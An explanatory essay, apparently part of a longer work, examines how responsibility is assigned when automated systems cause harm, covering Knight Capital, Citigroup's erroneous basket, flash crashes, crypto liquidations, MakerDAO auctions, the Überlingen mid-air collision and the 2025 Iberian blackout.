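### Knight Capital

On 1 August 2012, Knight Capital, a broker involved in about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares, lost more than $460 million on trades it made in 45 minutes. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) traced the loss to old code in the program that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges.

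Knight stopped using a function called Power Peg in 2003 but left it on its servers. Power Peg relied on a counter to stop sending orders once it had filled a customer's request. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and did not retest Power Peg. In July 2012 it installed new code that reused the setting that had once switched Power Peg on. A technician missed one of the eight servers, and no colleague checked the work. When customers' orders with that setting reached the eighth server, Power Peg started up without its counter and kept sending orders after the customers' requests had been filled.

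The server turned 212 customer orders into about 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Before the market opened, an internal system had sent staff 97 emails containing the words "Power Peg disabled", but nobody acted on them. While trying to fix the problem, staff removed the new code from the seven servers that had it, which caused the same fault there.

The SEC punished Knight for inadequate controls, not for the bug itself. It found that Knight had no check comparing the orders leaving this program with those entering it, and no procedure for deciding when to disconnect a faulty system. The account that collected the unwanted shares had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected it to anything that could stop trading. Knight ended up owning about $3.5 billion of some stocks and short about $3.15 billion of others. It had also missed a warning the previous October, when a trading desk lost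 nearly $7.5 million by quoting prices based on test data. Knight fixed that system without checking whether others could send mistaken orders.

According to the SEC, the breach began by 14 July 2011, when the rule first applied and more than a year before the loss. Knight agreed to pay $12 million without admitting or denying the findings. The SEC (2013) called the case its first enforcement action under the rule.

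Knight's trading also affected other traders. In 37 stocks, the price moved by more than 10 percent while Knight accounted for over half of the trading. The SEC noted that some people got worse prices as a result and others got better ones, but it did not need to work out who or by how much. The penalty, less than 3 percent of Knight's own loss, did not compensate any of them.

### Citigroup's $444 billion basket

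On 2 May 2022, a trader at Citigroup's London subsidiary meant to sell $58 million of European shares but typed the value into the field for the number of units, creating a $444 billion basket of orders across 349 stocks. *Final Notice* (2024), from the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), describes what happened next.

A pop-up window showed 711 warnings, but only the first 18 lines were visible without scrolling. Most were soft warnings that a trader could override, and this trader overrode all of them. Hard blocks, which traders cannot override, stopped $248 billion of the basket, and another control stopped $7 billion. Citigroup's systems passed the remaining $189 billion to an algorithm that was to sell it gradually over the day. The algorithm had sold $1.4 billion by the time the trader noticed the mistake and cancelled the rest, about 15 minutes after entering the order. Citigroup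 lost $48 million.

The London desk had no hard limit on the total value of a basket, although Citigroup's equivalent desk in New York had had one since 2013. London did have a hard limit of $2 billion for each stock, but the average order in this basket was about $1.3 billion, so most of a basket thousands of times too large could pass. After the incident, Citigroup cut the per-stock limit to $250 million.

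The second UK regulator involved, the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), focuses on the soundness of large financial firms. In its *Final Notice* (2024), the PRA criticised Citigroup for testing each trading system separately and never testing how orders flowed between them. Monitoring had failed too. One team was on leave, the team covering for it did not react to 284 alerts, and a third team's software had filtered out most of the alerts that team should have seen. The PRA considered these failings worse because it had repeatedly told Citigroup that its trading controls were poor.

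The FCA fined Citigroup £27.8 million and the PRA £33.9 million, both after a 30 percent discount for settling. The PRA's fine was its first under its algorithmic trading rules, according to 11KBW (2024), the chambers of a barrister who advised the PRA. The German regulator BaFin fined the group's German subsidiary €12.975 million (*Citigroup Global Markets Europe AG*, 2024). The subsidiary had outsourced monitoring of its trading programs to London, but BaFin held that it was still responsible for them, as Markets Media's *German Regulator Fines Citi for Fat Finger Trades* (2024) reports.

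An index of European shares outside the UK fell by just over 4 percent within five minutes of Citigroup's first sales, but neither UK regulator said that Citigroup had caused a crash. Both notices describe the sales as "coinciding with" a sharp short-term move in prices. The $1.4 billion of mistaken sales on a quiet bank holiday very likely contributed to the fall. But other programs must have sold too, or stopped buying, and the regulators could leave those programs' contribution aside because they were fining Citigroup for its controls.

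### Two crashes without a culprit

This method is little help when investigators cannot find a missing control. Between 9:33 and 9:45 on the morning of 15 October 2014, the yield on ten-year US government bonds fell by 0.16 percentage points and rebounded. Yields fall when prices rise, so this was a brief surge in price. Weak retail sales figures had come out an hour earlier, but there was no fresh news to explain the surge.

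Staff from five US agencies studied records of individual trades and found no single cause. Their report, the U.S. Department of the Treasury's *The U.S. Treasury Market on October 15, 2014* (2015), describes a market with few standing orders to buy or sell. Banks widened the gap between their buying and selling prices, and for a time offered hardly any bonds for sale. Fast-trading firms kept the gap narrow but offered smaller quantities. Both are ordinary ways to limit risk in a volatile market. Some firms also traded with themselves unusually often, but the staff could not tell whether this mattered. The staff named no firms, partly because of the same secrecy law that protected traders in 2010.

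The pound fell by about 9 percent against the dollar around midnight in London on 7 October 2016, early in the Asian trading day. *The 2016 Sterling Flash Episode* (Noss, Crowley-Reidy and Pedace, 2018) puts most of the fall within about 40 seconds. According to BSI Economics' *Analysis of the flash crash that hit the British pound*, the retailer Sports Direct lost £15 million, or around 5 percent of its net profit.

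The BIS's *Report on sterling "flash event" released by the Markets Committee* (2017) lists several factors behind the sterling flash crash: the quiet hour, sales by firms hedging options, stop-loss orders, and staff who knew too little about which algorithms suited the conditions. The committee of central bankers did not examine individual banks' conduct, although newspapers had reported that regulators were looking at a Citigroup trader in Japan. Citigroup said its trading operations had worked appropriately. According to The Irish Times' *What caused October's sterling flash crash?* (2017), the committee could not rule out mistyped orders or market abuse, but had "little, if any, hard data" for either.

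In *Flash Crash in an OTC Market*, Schroeder, Allan and colleagues (2018) later used confidential records of currency derivatives trades to examine how the fall spread. Dealers, mostly banks, cut their trading to less than 1 percent of its usual volume. They normally pass on the risk of a client's trade by trading with one another. Such trades usually make up 61 percent of the market, but their share fell to 2 percent during the crash. A dealer who bought pounds from a client was then likely to be stuck with them, so each dealer had a good reason to stop buying, but by all stopping at once they made one another's position worse.

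Dealers in this market have no obligation to keep trading. The FCA's *New data sheds light on sterling flash crash* (2018) notes that the EU's main trading rules did not cover immediate currency trades at all. A regulator would therefore have found few duties that a firm could have breached. Central banks added a principle to a new code of conduct for currency traders, asking them to consider whether their trading will disrupt the market, but the code is voluntary.

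### Halts, price bands and cancelled trades

Regulators also give duties to venues, which can see the combined effect of their members' programs. The FCA handbook's copy of *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/584* requires venues to have policies for managing volatility, suspending members' access and cancelling trades. Venues must also require members to have their own means of shutting programs off.

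The best-known tool is the *circuit breaker*, a rule that automatically halts activity when prices or another measure move too far. US exchanges pause all share trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7 percent below the previous day's close, and again at 13 percent. At 20 percent they close for the day. The London Stock Exchange halts individual shares and reopens them with an auction. *Catching a falling knife* (Allan and Bercich, 2017) explains that this gives buyers time to arrive and brings all the orders together.

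Price bands apply to individual shares. US exchanges introduced them in 2013 and now reject trades too far from a share's average price over the previous five minutes. The limit is typically 5 percent for large companies. If quotes stay at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading in that share pauses. Price bands would have prevented Accenture's shares from trading at one cent, as they did during the flash crash.

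Such safeguards can also interfere with each other. On 24 August 2015, US price bands triggered 1,278 trading pauses in 471 shares and funds. To judge whether a fund is underpriced, traders need current prices for the shares it holds. Trading in many of those shares was paused, so some funds fell much further than their holdings. In the sterling crash, CME paused trading in currency futures, whose prices many dealers use as a reference. *The October 2016 sterling flash episode* (Noss, Pedace and colleagues, 2017) suggests that the pause may have amplified the fall. A halt on one venue can push sellers onto others, or leave traders there without a price they trust.

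When prevention fails, a venue can cancel trades. After the flash crash, US exchanges fixed the price thresholds for cancellation in advance, so that traders would know which trades would stand. Knight was one of the first large firms affected. For an error in so many stocks, the threshold was a 30 percent price move. Only six of Knight's stocks had moved that far, so it had to keep its trades in the rest. A more generous policy would have rescued the careless firm at the expense of whoever had traded with it, so the strict threshold probably made the right party bear the loss.

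The London Metal Exchange had far more discretion. On 8 March 2022, the price of nickel more than doubled in a few hours to over $100,000 a tonne, and the exchange cancelled all of that day's trades, worth about $12 billion. The people who had sold at those prices lost their profits. The FCA later fined the exchange £9.2 million, the first time it had fined a UK exchange. Only junior staff had been on duty overnight. They had widened the price bands, which were meant to slow this kind of rise, and then removed them for an hour.

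### Suing an exchange

The hedge fund Elliott and the trading firm Jane Street sued the exchange over the nickel trades it cancelled, together seeking about $470 million. The High Court in London rejected their claims in 2023, and the Court of Appeal upheld the decision in 2024. The judges accepted that the exchange's rules allowed it to cancel trades in a disorderly market and that it had acted rationally. A regulator can therefore fine a venue for how it ran the market even when the venue does not have to compensate the traders.

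US stock exchanges have even stronger protection. They police their own members under the SEC's supervision, and courts give them absolute immunity from damages claims over that regulatory work. In 2005, a federal appeals court applied this immunity to a trader's claim over how Nasdaq had announced the cancellation of trades. The immunity is meant to let officials make quick decisions in a crisis without fearing a lawsuit from whichever side loses.

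The immunity does not cover everything an exchange does. When Facebook went public in May 2012, a flaw in Nasdaq's software delayed the start of trading and left brokers unsure whether their orders had gone through. The next year, a judge ruled that Nasdaq was immune for its decision not to halt trading, but not for designing and testing its software badly. Nasdaq settled with investors for $26.5 million. It had already paid the SEC $10 million in a case the agency cited in its Knight order as an example of weak system design.

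A US statute sets a different standard for futures exchanges. A trader can sue an exchange for failing to enforce its rules, but must prove that the exchange acted in bad faith, not just carelessly.

### How automatic liquidation closed winning positions

On crypto exchanges, the venue's own programs can do much of the selling. On 10 October 2025, President Trump threatened an additional 100 percent tariff on Chinese goods, and cryptocurrency prices fell sharply. Within a day, exchanges' automatic systems closed about $19 billion of customers' positions, according to the data firm CoinGlass. Customers lost considerably less than that, because the figure is the full size of the positions, many of which were bought largely on credit.

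Most of these positions were in perpetual futures, contracts that follow the price of a coin and never expire. Suppose Ana bets on a rise by buying futures on ten bitcoins at $120,000 each, a position worth $1.2 million, and deposits $60,000 as security. If the price falls by $6,000, her deposit is gone, so the exchange's liquidation engine tries to sell her position just before the price reaches $114,000. That sale pushes the price down, which can trigger the liquidation of the next customer's position, as with stop-loss orders.

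When prices fall fast, the engine may act too late. If the best price available is $110,000, closing Ana's position creates a loss of $100,000, and her deposit covers only $60,000. Exchanges keep an insurance fund for shortfalls like the remaining $40,000. When the fund is not enough, they use *auto-deleveraging*, which closes the position of someone on the winning side.

Suppose Ben had bet on a fall by selling futures on ten bitcoins at $120,000. When the price drops to $110,000, his profit is $100,000. On exchanges that settle at the loser's bankruptcy price, the engine matches his position with Ana's at $114,000 and closes both. Ben receives $60,000, all from Ana's deposit, and the $40,000 shortfall comes out of his profit. The exchange usually starts by closing the positions of customers with the highest profits and the most borrowing.

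Ben may face a worse problem than losing part of his profit. If he owned ten bitcoins and had sold the futures as a hedge, he is now fully exposed to any further fall and must either accept that risk or sell his coins during the crash. Auto-deleveraging closed $2.1 billion of positions in 12 minutes that day on the exchange Hyperliquid, according to Tarun Chitra and colleagues in *Autodeleveraging* (2025).

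Ben did nothing wrong, and the exchange had warned him in its terms that this could happen. The procedure also has a sensible purpose, since futures winners are paid with losers' money and an exchange without enough of it would otherwise fail. But the exchange now does more than host other people's programs. It sets the liquidation thresholds, runs the program that sells, and chooses which customers cover the shortfall. If those sales deepen the fall, the exchange is a contributor under any of the causal tests.

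### Binance's collateral prices

Binance, the largest crypto exchange, also had a problem with how it valued the tokens that customers used as security for their futures. One of these was USDe, which is designed to stay at one dollar. Binance valued it by its price on Binance's own market, which fell to about 65 cents during the crash, while on other large markets it traded much closer to a dollar.

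A customer who had deposited 100,000 USDe and needed $70,000 of security had enough when each token was valued at one dollar. At 65 cents, the deposit counted for only $65,000, and the engine liquidated the position even if the customer's bet had not moved. Two other tokens, which represent deposits of ether and solana, also fell far below the value of the coins behind them. Binance had announced on 6 October that it would start valuing those two by the coins behind them on 14 October. The announcement suggests that Binance knew of a better method, but it doesn't prove that anyone there expected a crash to reveal the flaw in the old one.

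Binance paid about $283 million in compensation to customers who had used the three tokens as security. It then offered a further $400 million, made up of $300 million in vouchers for customers with heavy liquidation losses and a $100 million loan fund for firms. It said it did not accept liability for customers' losses and described the offer as a way to rebuild confidence.

Binance also argued that the tokens had not caused the crash, because the market reached its lowest point at about 21:20 UTC and the tokens did not lose their value until after 21:36. If these times are right, the collateral prices cannot explain the main fall. They can still be a but-for cause of an individual customer's loss, if that customer would have avoided liquidation had USDe been valued at a dollar. Binance paid for roughly these losses, and its refusal to accept liability is most convincing for the rest.

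A customer who wants more faces Binance's terms, which require arbitration. In an earlier case about Binance's sale of derivatives, Ontario's Court of Appeal refused in 2024 to enforce a clause requiring arbitration in Hong Kong. Arbitration there would have cost tens of thousands of dollars, several times what a typical investor had put in. Elsewhere, such a clause may keep small claims out of court. The claimant would also have to show which part of the loss came from Binance's prices or a failure of its systems, and which part came from the wider fall in the market.

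### Zero bids at MakerDAO

MakerDAO is a lending system that runs as programs on the Ethereum blockchain. No company was in charge of its market, and holders of a token called MKR vote on its rules. In 2020 a borrower could lock up ether, Ethereum's currency, and borrow Dai, a token meant to be worth a dollar. If the ether's value fell below 150 percent of the debt, the system auctioned the ether to repay the loan, charged a 13 percent penalty and returned anything left over. Most of the bidders were programs run by other people.

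On 12 March 2020, ether lost more than 40 percent of its value. So many people tried to use Ethereum at once that transaction fees rose steeply, and many bidding programs did not offer high enough fees for their bids to arrive in time. A few bidders noticed that they had no competition and bid zero. An auction closed if nobody made a higher bid within ten minutes, so these bidders won about $8.3 million of ether and paid only the transaction fees.

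Suppose a borrower has 50 ether and a debt of 4,000 Dai. At $115 each, the ether is worth $5,750, about 144 percent of the debt, so the system auctions it. In a competitive auction, the borrower owes 4,520 Dai including the penalty and gets back ether worth about $1,230. If the winning bid is zero, the borrower gets nothing back and the lending system is short by 4,000 Dai.

All the programs had followed their code, and the auction rules allowed a bid of zero. A minimum price would have prevented the worst outcomes. MKR holders soon extended the ten-minute period to six hours. The system covered its shortfall by creating and selling new MKR tokens, which diluted the existing holders. In September 2020, MKR holders voted not to compensate the borrowers.

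One borrower, Peter Johnson, had filed a class action in California that April, seeking about $28 million from the Maker Foundation, which had developed the system, and related organisations. Johnson argued that they had led borrowers to expect to lose only the 13 percent penalty. His claim was therefore largely about what the organisations had told borrowers, rather than whether anyone owed them a well-designed auction. In September 2020 the court sent the dispute to arbitration, as the foundation's terms of use required.

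Binance's customers and MakerDAO's borrowers both depended on the venue's goodwill for compensation, but Binance had more reason to pay. It had a business to protect and could decide to pay within days. At MakerDAO, the people voting on compensation held tokens that would have lost value if it were paid.

### When every firm complies

Duties to maintain controls have advantages over assigning blame after harm occurs. A missing limit is easy to prove from a firm's own records. Regulators can also act before anyone is harmed, as the PRA tried to do when it warned Citigroup. These duties work well against errors by a single firm, where a few lines of code can prevent hundreds of millions in losses.

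These controls do much less to prevent emergent harm. Suppose a regulator requires each owner in the five-seller market to set a reasonable order limit, and each chooses 25 units. Each program sells 20 units and passes the check, but the price still collapses because the total of 100 units exceeds the 60 the market can absorb. Waddell & Reed's 2010 order would probably have passed too, since it was neither a mistake nor beyond the firm's means.

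Good controls can contribute to the harm. Suppose ten firms supply most of the buy orders in a market, and each sets its program to withdraw after a 3 percent fall. When the price drops that far, all ten withdraw at once and most of the buy orders disappear. A supervisor who inspected the programs one at a time would approve each of them. The dealers in the sterling crash behaved in much this way, though the records do not show how many were following preset limits.

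Lawmakers have been cautious about requiring firms to stay in the market. EU rules require firms that regularly act as market makers on a venue to sign an agreement to quote prices for at least half of the venue's trading hours. The obligation does not apply in exceptional circumstances, including extreme volatility across most of the venue's products. Without that exception, the rule could force a firm to keep buying until it failed, so firms might well decide not to be market makers.

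Firm-level duties are still useful because they remove the errors that are easiest to prevent and leave fewer shocks for the rest of the market to absorb. But only someone who can see total selling can limit it. In the five-seller example, the venue could hold sales to 55 units by cutting each order to 11. It would then have to explain to five owners, each well within its own limit, why it had refused nearly half of a lawful order to prevent a collapse that did not occur.

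## Incompatible rules: a mid-air collision and a power blackout

A financial regulator can usually look for a missing control inside one firm, but that doesn't help when every system has its controls and the controls work against each other. On the night of 1 July 2002, two aircraft collided above the German town of Überlingen after two systems meant to prevent collisions gave one crew opposite instructions. All 71 people on the two aircraft died, most of them children. On 28 April 2025, power plants in Spain disconnected to protect their own equipment, which contributed to a blackout across two countries.

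### The last fifty seconds

A Boeing 757 carrying cargo for DHL was flying north from Bergamo to Brussels with a crew of two. A Tupolev of the Russian company Bashkirian Airlines was flying west from Moscow to Barcelona with 69 people on board. Both were at about 36,000 feet, in German airspace that the Swiss company Skyguide controlled from Zurich.

Both aircraft also carried TCAS, a collision-avoidance system that works independently of controllers on the ground. Each aircraft's TCAS computer tracks nearby aircraft by radio and estimates when they will be closest. At that height, it issues a warning about 48 seconds before that moment and an instruction, called a resolution advisory, about 35 seconds before. The two computers coordinate so that one crew hears "climb" and the other "descend". The pilots have to carry out the manoeuvre themselves.

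Germany's air-accident investigators, the BFU, used the aircraft's recorders, radar and radio to reconstruct what followed. The times below come from their *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004) and are two hours behind local time.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 21:34:42 | TCAS warns both crews of nearby traffic |
| 21:34:49 | The controller tells the Tupolev to descend to 35,000 feet |
| 21:34:56 | TCAS instructs the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend |
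| 21:35:03 | The controller repeats the instruction to descend |
| 21:35:10 | TCAS instructs the Boeing to descend faster |
| 21:35:19 | The Boeing's crew report their TCAS descent by radio |
| 21:35:24 | TCAS instructs the Tupolev to climb faster |
| 21:35:32 | The aircraft collide at 34,890 feet |

The controller took nearly eight seconds to speak his message, and the Tupolev's pilots were just starting down when the TCAS climb command sounded. The copilot, who had no official role on that flight, pointed out the command. The instructor in command answered that the controller was guiding them down. The controller then repeated his order and added that the other aircraft was ahead to the right, when it was to the left.

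The Boeing's captain followed TCAS within two seconds. He was alone at the controls because his copilot had gone to the lavatory, and the radio frequency was busy, so the crew could not report the descent for 23 seconds. By then the controller had turned to another screen to deal with a delayed Airbus and did not hear them.

The two systems' instructions conflicted partly by chance. TCAS instructed the Boeing to descend because it was slightly lower than the Tupolev, by about 50 feet. If the Tupolev had been lower, TCAS would presumably have instructed it to descend, as the controller did.

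### Which instruction took priority

TCAS works only if both crews follow it, because each aircraft's advisory is based on the other aircraft following its own. The BFU concluded that pilots should therefore follow an advisory whatever a controller tells them. Before the accident, no binding international rule made this clear.

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency for air travel, had warned against manoeuvring in the opposite direction to an advisory, but put the warning in an annex that mostly covered technical specifications. Its operating procedures, where such a rule naturally belonged, left pilots free to use their "best judgement" to resolve a conflict.

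The manufacturer's guide to TCAS was also inconsistent. It described the system as a backup to air traffic control, which could suggest that the controller had priority. Elsewhere, it required pilots to follow an advisory even if it conflicted with a controller's clearance, except in an emergency.

Both readings also appeared in the Tupolev's flight manual. One chapter described looking out of the window and correctly carrying out controllers' instructions as the most important means of avoiding a collision, with TCAS as an additional instrument. Another chapter banned any manoeuvre contrary to an advisory, but a table listed the response to "climb" as a recommendation. The crew's descent was consistent with one part of their manual and prohibited by another. The Boeing's manual was clearer in telling crews never to manoeuvre against an advisory, and the Boeing's pilots had practised this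 in a simulator. The Tupolev's operator had no simulator equipped with TCAS.

Under the controllers' rules, a controller was not to interfere once a pilot reported following an advisory, and stopped being responsible for separating an aircraft once it left its clearance to follow one. On a literal reading, the Zurich controller's responsibility for keeping these two aircraft apart ended when the Boeing began to descend. He gave his second order a few seconds later, unaware of the descent. TCAS did not automatically send advisories to the ground, so the rule against interfering depended on a radio message, which he never heard.

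### What the investigators found

The BFU named two immediate causes. The controller noticed the conflict too late, and the Tupolev's crew kept descending against their advisory. It also named three systemic causes. Regulators and manufacturers had introduced TCAS with incomplete and partly contradictory rules. Skyguide's management had not made sure that controllers staffed every open workstation at night, and for years it had tolerated one controller working alone while the other rested.

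That night, Skyguide was also reorganising its airspace and had put its radar into a reduced mode. This removed a visual warning of approaching conflicts, and the Zurich controller did not know it was gone. Technicians had switched off the main telephone connection to neighbouring control centres, and the backup had a fault. A controller in Karlsruhe saw the danger more than two minutes before the collision but could not get through to Zurich. Other staff were in the Zurich control room, but the controller there did not know they were available to help.

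To keep the aircraft the required distance apart, the controller had to order the Tupolev's descent by 21:33:49, a minute earlier than he did. His order could still have prevented the collision if the Boeing had stayed at 36,000 feet. The Tupolev was at 34,890 feet when they collided, so it would have passed about 1,100 feet below the Boeing.

The Boeing crew's descent was therefore a but-for cause of 71 deaths, including their own. The crew descended as their training required, and the BFU found that they had reacted correctly. The but-for test does not distinguish between the two crews, because either could have prevented the collision by ignoring the instruction it followed.

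Officials had also had a warning in January 2001, when two Japanese airliners came within about 135 metres of each other after one crew followed a controller and the other followed TCAS. Violent evasive manoeuvres injured about 100 people. Japan's investigators called for a clear priority rule, but their report came out 11 days after the collision at Überlingen. In November 2003, ICAO changed its rules so that pilots must follow an advisory even if a controller contradicts it. The agency that wrote the conflicting texts could probably have foreseen the danger better than either crew, but no court judged its conduct.

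### The Swiss convictions

In August 2006, Swiss prosecutors charged eight Skyguide employees with negligent manslaughter and negligent disruption of public transport. SKYbrary's *B752/T154, Skyguide, Uberlingen Germany, 2002* (2022) lists three managers, the leader of the maintenance project, another technician, a technical system manager, a supervisor and the controller who had been resting. All pleaded not guilty.

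On 4 September 2007, the district court in Bülach, near Zurich, convicted the three managers and gave each a suspended one-year prison sentence. It fined the project leader 13,500 Swiss francs and acquitted the other four, and nobody appealed.

The court faulted the managers for allowing a single controller to work at night. According to Swissinfo's *Four Skyguide employees found guilty* (2007), the judges held that two controllers on duty could have avoided the collision, and that the managers knew the repairs would make the controller's work harder. DW's *Air Traffic Execs Guilty* (2007) quotes the presiding judge, Rainer Hohler, as calling single-controller nights completely contrary to "air traffic security principles".

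The practice of working alone in light traffic counted against the managers but helped some of their staff, who were acquitted partly because it was common at the time. These outcomes can be reconciled because a controller who takes a customary break can reasonably assume that the company has considered the risks, and considering them was the managers' job.

Prosecutors did not charge Skyguide's chief executive. They reasoned that he had not known about the conditions in the control room and had no "direct responsibility" for them. By this reasoning, senior people could avoid charges by remaining uninformed. Thompson proposes naming in advance the person who must oversee a structure. This would make ignorance harder to use as a defence, because not knowing would itself be a failure to do the job.

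### Germany's liability for Swiss controllers

Bashkirian Airlines sued Germany for €2.6 million, and in July 2006 a court in Konstanz found Germany liable. According to Business Recorder, the court held that securing the airspace was a sovereign task that Germany had never effectively transferred to Switzerland. Germany could not avoid liability by pointing to Skyguide, a private company to which it had unconstitutionally handed over the work.

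The investigators had treated it as a fact that a letter of agreement made Zurich responsible for traffic in that area and that Zurich was directing it. In the court's view, the agreement could determine who gave the instructions without determining who had to pay for mistakes. The same distinction could apply when an AI company delegates a task to another company's agent.

Germany appealed but reached an agreement with the airline in 2013, before a higher court had ruled on the legal questions, so the Konstanz judgment is a weak precedent. According to DW's *Germany Found Responsible for 2002 Mid-Air Collision*, DHL and 19 insurers also wanted €36 million from Germany, and Skyguide's insurer wanted €2.5 million from Bashkirian. The airline was therefore both a claimant and a defendant in separate cases over the same collision.

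Most of the victims' families were not part of this dispute. Skyguide had made out-of-court settlements with families in 2003 and 2004.

### The makers of the avoidance system

Some families also sued Honeywell and ACSS, the American manufacturers of TCAS, arguing that the system was defective. US courts declined to hear the claims because they considered another country's courts more suitable, and the litigation moved to Barcelona.

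The BFU had found no sign of a malfunction, so the families could not simply blame a broken part. In 2010 the Barcelona court held the companies responsible for something they had failed to do. A provincial court heard an appeal in 2012, and Spain's Supreme Court ruled in January 2015. Both courts appear to have upheld the finding of liability.

The headnote to the Tribunal Supremo's *Sentencia 649/2014, de 13 de enero de 2015* (2015) lists two defences: that the product complied with civil aviation rules and needed official authorisation, and that others, in particular air traffic control, had contributed to the accident. The court used the 1973 Hague Convention on product liability to determine which law applied. The convention covers harm from misleading descriptions and inadequate instructions as well as from faulty parts.

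The investigators' findings suggest two possible omissions, one in the guide and one in the TCAS software. The guide lacked a plain statement that an advisory takes priority over a controller. The software could reverse its advisories if a crew did the opposite, but only once the aircraft were more than 100 feet apart in the new direction. Both aircraft descended almost together and stayed within 100 feet of each other, so TCAS kept telling the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend.

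Engineers had proposed a change to TCAS for this situation before the accident. Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organisation, calculated that the change would have prevented the collision if the Boeing's crew had obeyed the new instruction and the Tupolev had kept descending. Later versions include it.

Official approval seems a weak defence against this kind of claim, because a regulator can certify that a device performs as specified without testing what happens when one pilot obeys it and another obeys a controller. But the manufacturers could not have solved the whole problem, because a clearer guide would still have conflicted with the Tupolev's manual and with ICAO's more permissive wording. The same difficulty arises for any connected product that has to work with equipment or procedures its maker does not control.

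### Why investigators avoid assigning blame

German law required the BFU to follow the international rule against assigning blame, and Swiss investigators worked under a similar law. The Swiss Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau stated in its report on a July 2001 near-collision close to Zurich that legal assessment was not a concern of its investigation.

The main argument for this rule is that people speak more freely when the investigator is not trying to punish them. The Zurich controller gave the BFU four interviews and answered all its questions. The investigators called his statements essential to their analysis of events in the control room. For instance, a recording of the radio traffic could not have shown that he did not know the visual warning was missing. He was also under criminal investigation, and if the interviews had been part of the prosecution, a lawyer might well have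 advised him to say much less.

But lawyers and journalists can also read a published report, and the Swiss court's reasoning on staffing closely matches two of the systemic causes in the German report. In England, the Court of Appeal ruled in 2014 that a judge in a civil case can admit an official air-accident report as evidence and decide how much weight to give it. US law bars the National Transportation Safety Board's own reports from civil damages cases, but courts admit its investigators' factual reports. EU rules protect witness statements and cockpit recordings, but a court can order their disclosure if the benefit outweighs the harm to future investigations.

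People also tend to read blame into the report. Swissinfo said the German investigators had attributed the accident largely to negligence by Skyguide and partly to the Russian pilots' fault, but neither "negligence" nor "fault" appears in the report's list of causes. FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism* described Skyguide as the most widely criticised party, which is accurate but makes the report sound like a verdict.

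Governments did much the same in the dissenting statements published with the report. The Tupolev had dropped about 110 feet below the height the controller assigned, and Switzerland argued that this contributed to the collision. Russia argued that its pilots could not have followed the advisory because they were already far below their original height. That argument is hard to accept because the Tupolev's TCAS computer recorded a height of about 36,000 feet when the advisory came. Bahrain, where the Boeing was registered, wanted more emphasis on Skyguide's management.

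Keeping investigators' interviews out of court is therefore more realistic than keeping their conclusions out. A prosecutor can still question the same people separately, after warning them of their rights. For AI agents, a similar arrangement could encourage companies to hand over logs and explain their agents' settings, but victims would need another way to obtain the underlying records.

### The moral crumple zone

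The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term *moral crumple zone* for the tendency of blame to fall on the human closest to a failed automated system, even if that person had little control over it. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, the person absorbs the blame and protects the reputation of the technology and the organisation behind it.

The Zurich controller fits this description well. He was working two positions with reduced equipment, and his screen could not show which instructions either crew had received from TCAS. Skyguide at first blamed the Russian pilot, and at the trial some of its employees blamed the controller for not following procedures. He could not answer them because Vitaly Kaloyev, a Russian architect whose wife and two children had died on the Tupolev, had stabbed him to death at his home in February 2004.

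The crumple-zone argument applies less easily to the four people the court convicted. None of them had been directing the aircraft, but they had the kind of control that the blamed person lacks in that argument. The managers could have put a second controller on duty, and the project leader was in charge of the maintenance that had disabled equipment. The prosecutors rejected the attempt to put all the blame on the dead controller and pointed to a culture of negligence in the company.

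Still, the case is only partial evidence against Elish's idea. The controller died before prosecutors brought charges, so nobody can know whether they would have charged him too. They did charge his colleague, who was not in the room. Responsibility stopped at middle management and did not reach the chief executive or the officials who had written contradictory rules for TCAS. After the verdict, Skyguide attributed the accident mainly to "systemic causes in the interplay between people, technology and procedures". This was accurate but incomplete, because managers had decided some of those procedures.

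Swiss prosecutors have since charged a front-line controller over a near-collision. 1815.ch's *Fluglotse steht wegen Beinahe-Kollision vor Gericht* describes an appeal hearing at which the prosecutor asked for a suspended fine and argued that the controller had paid too little attention. The court in Bülach had acquitted him because no collision had happened. Skyguide feared that such prosecutions would discourage staff from reporting their own mistakes.

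A useful test for a crumple zone is to ask what the accused person could have changed before the accident. The Skyguide managers could have changed the rota months earlier. The controller on duty could have called his colleague back only if he had realised he needed help, and much of the equipment that would have alerted him was switched off.

### How protecting each power plant brought down the grid

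In the Iberian blackout, nobody had to choose between two conflicting instructions. The first power plants disconnected at 12:32 on 28 April 2025. According to Digital Substation, a trade publication, the main cascade lasted about 90 seconds and cut off all demand on both national grids, 25,638 megawatts in Spain and 5,900 in Portugal. Restoring supply took 16 hours in Spain and 12 in Portugal.

*28 April 2025 Blackout*, by the association of Europe's electricity grid operators (ENTSO-E), describes the event as the first blackout in continental Europe's connected grid in which generators disconnected one after another while voltage increased. Large blackouts more often involve overloaded lines or a shortage of generation.

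Voltage depends largely on *reactive power*, the part of an alternating current's power that moves back and forth without doing useful work. Supplying reactive power raises the voltage, and absorbing it lowers the voltage. Long power lines supply it when they carry little current, so grid operators need some power plants or other equipment to absorb the surplus.

Each plant also has protection settings that disconnect it if the voltage gets too high, because high voltage can damage equipment. If the plant was absorbing reactive power, disconnecting it raises the voltage further for the others. Suppose, with invented numbers, that four plants disconnect at 110, 111, 112 and 113 percent of normal voltage, and that losing any one of them raises the voltage by 1.5 percentage points. A disturbance that lifts the voltage to 109.9 percent disconnects none of them. If the voltage reaches 110 percent,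 the first plant disconnects and the voltage rises to 111.5. The second then disconnects, which raises it to 113, and the other two disconnect as well. Stop-loss orders can produce the same kind of chain in a falling market.

### What the European panel concluded

A panel of 49 experts from grid operators, regulators and coordination centres published its final report on 20 March 2026. In its summary, ENTSO-E (2026) attributes the blackout to many interacting factors. Power had been oscillating across the grid. Voltage and reactive-power control had gaps, and practices for regulating voltage differed. Some plants cut their output quickly and others disconnected. Stabilising equipment was unevenly distributed across the grid.

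The rapid cuts in output mattered because many of Spain's wind and solar plants ran with a fixed ratio between useful power and reactive power. If such a plant absorbs 10 units of reactive power while producing 100 units of useful power, it absorbs only 5 when its output drops to 50, and the voltage rises. Spain's older voltage-control procedure left it to conventional plants to adjust to the voltage, so a solar plant could follow its rules and still make the problem worse. In June 2025 Spain's energy regulator approved a new procedure that allows renewable plants to help control voltage.

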